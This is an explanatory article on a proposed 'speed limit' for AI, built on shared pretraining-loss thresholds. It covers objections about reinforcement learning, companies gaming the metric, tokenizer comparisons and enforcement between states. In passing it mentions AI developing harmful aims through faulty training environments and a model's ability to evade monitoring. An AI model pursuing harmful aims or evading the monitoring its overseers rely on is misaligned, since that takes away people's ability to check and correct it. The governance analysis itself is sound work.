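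On November 22, OpenAI's chief scientist, Pachocki (2026), published the scores of the company's models in *Perplexity and Intelligence* and proposed loss as a measure that developers could share. *OpenAI's Chief Scientist Wants a Speed Limit on AI* (Faisal, 2026) lists scores of about 0.99 for GPT-3.5, 0.91 for GPT-4 and below 0.8 for recent models. Pachocki expects important new abilities to appear between about 0.70 and 0.68. He proposed that companies agree on "common limits", based on loss and other measurements, and not cross them until researchers reach a specific goal in understanding and monitoring AI. One such goal would be finding a replacement for today's practice of reading a model's written reasoning.

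A loss limit has a great advantage over a cap on FLOP because regulators don't have to estimate how quickly algorithms improve. If better algorithms let a company reach the same loss with a third of the computation, the limit still applies at that loss. It would also have accounted for the recent acceleration in pretraining progress. Cotra and Denain (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, found that OpenAI's loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by 0.156 a year after that, seven times as fast. Going from 0.76 to 0.70 would take 2.7 years at the old rate and less than five months at the new one.

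Kaplan welcomed the proposal on December 4 but listed three weaknesses. The first is that loss leaves out gains from reinforcement learning. oaoage's *Anthropic の研究* (2026) gives his comparison of OpenAI's models, using Anthropic's own index of overall capability:

| Model | Pre-training loss | Capability score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |

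A limit of 0.89 would have stopped GPT-4.5 and allowed o3, the more capable model. Similarly, Anthropic's Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet had nearly the same loss but scored 130, 133 and 140. A cap on FLOP might also have missed much of this progress, because o1's extra training took so little compute.

Kaplan's second objection is that companies could cheat while giving up almost nothing, because changes in training can worsen the loss without making the model less useful. Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026) give an extreme example in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*. A model that never produces the letter Z would have an infinite loss on ordinary text but could still be very capable. They think competent auditors could catch obvious tricks by reading the training code, or by training the model a little more to see what it can really do. Auditors would find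 it harder to judge a company that had changed its training method for a plausible reason.

Kaplan also worries that the limit would push companies towards reinforcement learning, which he considers more likely to produce AI with harmful aims. 凤凰网's *Anthropic回应AI限速设想* (2026) reports that Anthropic has thousands of environments for this kind of training and evidence that faulty ones contributed to some recent incidents. If Kaplan is right, a loss limit could make each new model more dangerous even as it slowed progress. He would also track a finished model's overall ability, its ability to evade monitoring, and how much AI speeds up AI research.

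Ivanov, in *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%*, estimates that open models with the same loss still improve 52% as fast as the best open models do (range 35% to 75%). If that held for the leading companies, two years under a loss limit would produce roughly one year of normal progress. It might not hold, because companies that could no longer improve pre-training would put more effort into everything else.

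Comparing companies also takes care. Davidmanheim (2026), in *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but*, points out that Anthropic divides text into more tokens than OpenAI does, which lowers its average loss per token. If two models predict a passage equally well, with a total loss of 91, but one divides it into 130 tokens and the other into 182, their averages are 0.70 and 0.50. Regulators could fix this by dividing the total loss by the number of characters instead. Larsen and colleagues think an outside body could easily prepare a common test text. They support the proposal despite its faults, partly because companies could later add limits on other kinds of progress.

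Among companies under one government, a loss limit could work as one of several measures if auditors had access to the models and the training code. It would be much weaker between rival states. Inspectors would need to run a secret test on models that each government wanted to protect, probably in a neutral data centre like the one Harack and colleagues propose. They would also need to know that no better model existed elsewhere. Because they could not test an undeclared model, a loss limit between states would depend on the same monitoring of chips as MIRI's cap on training runs.
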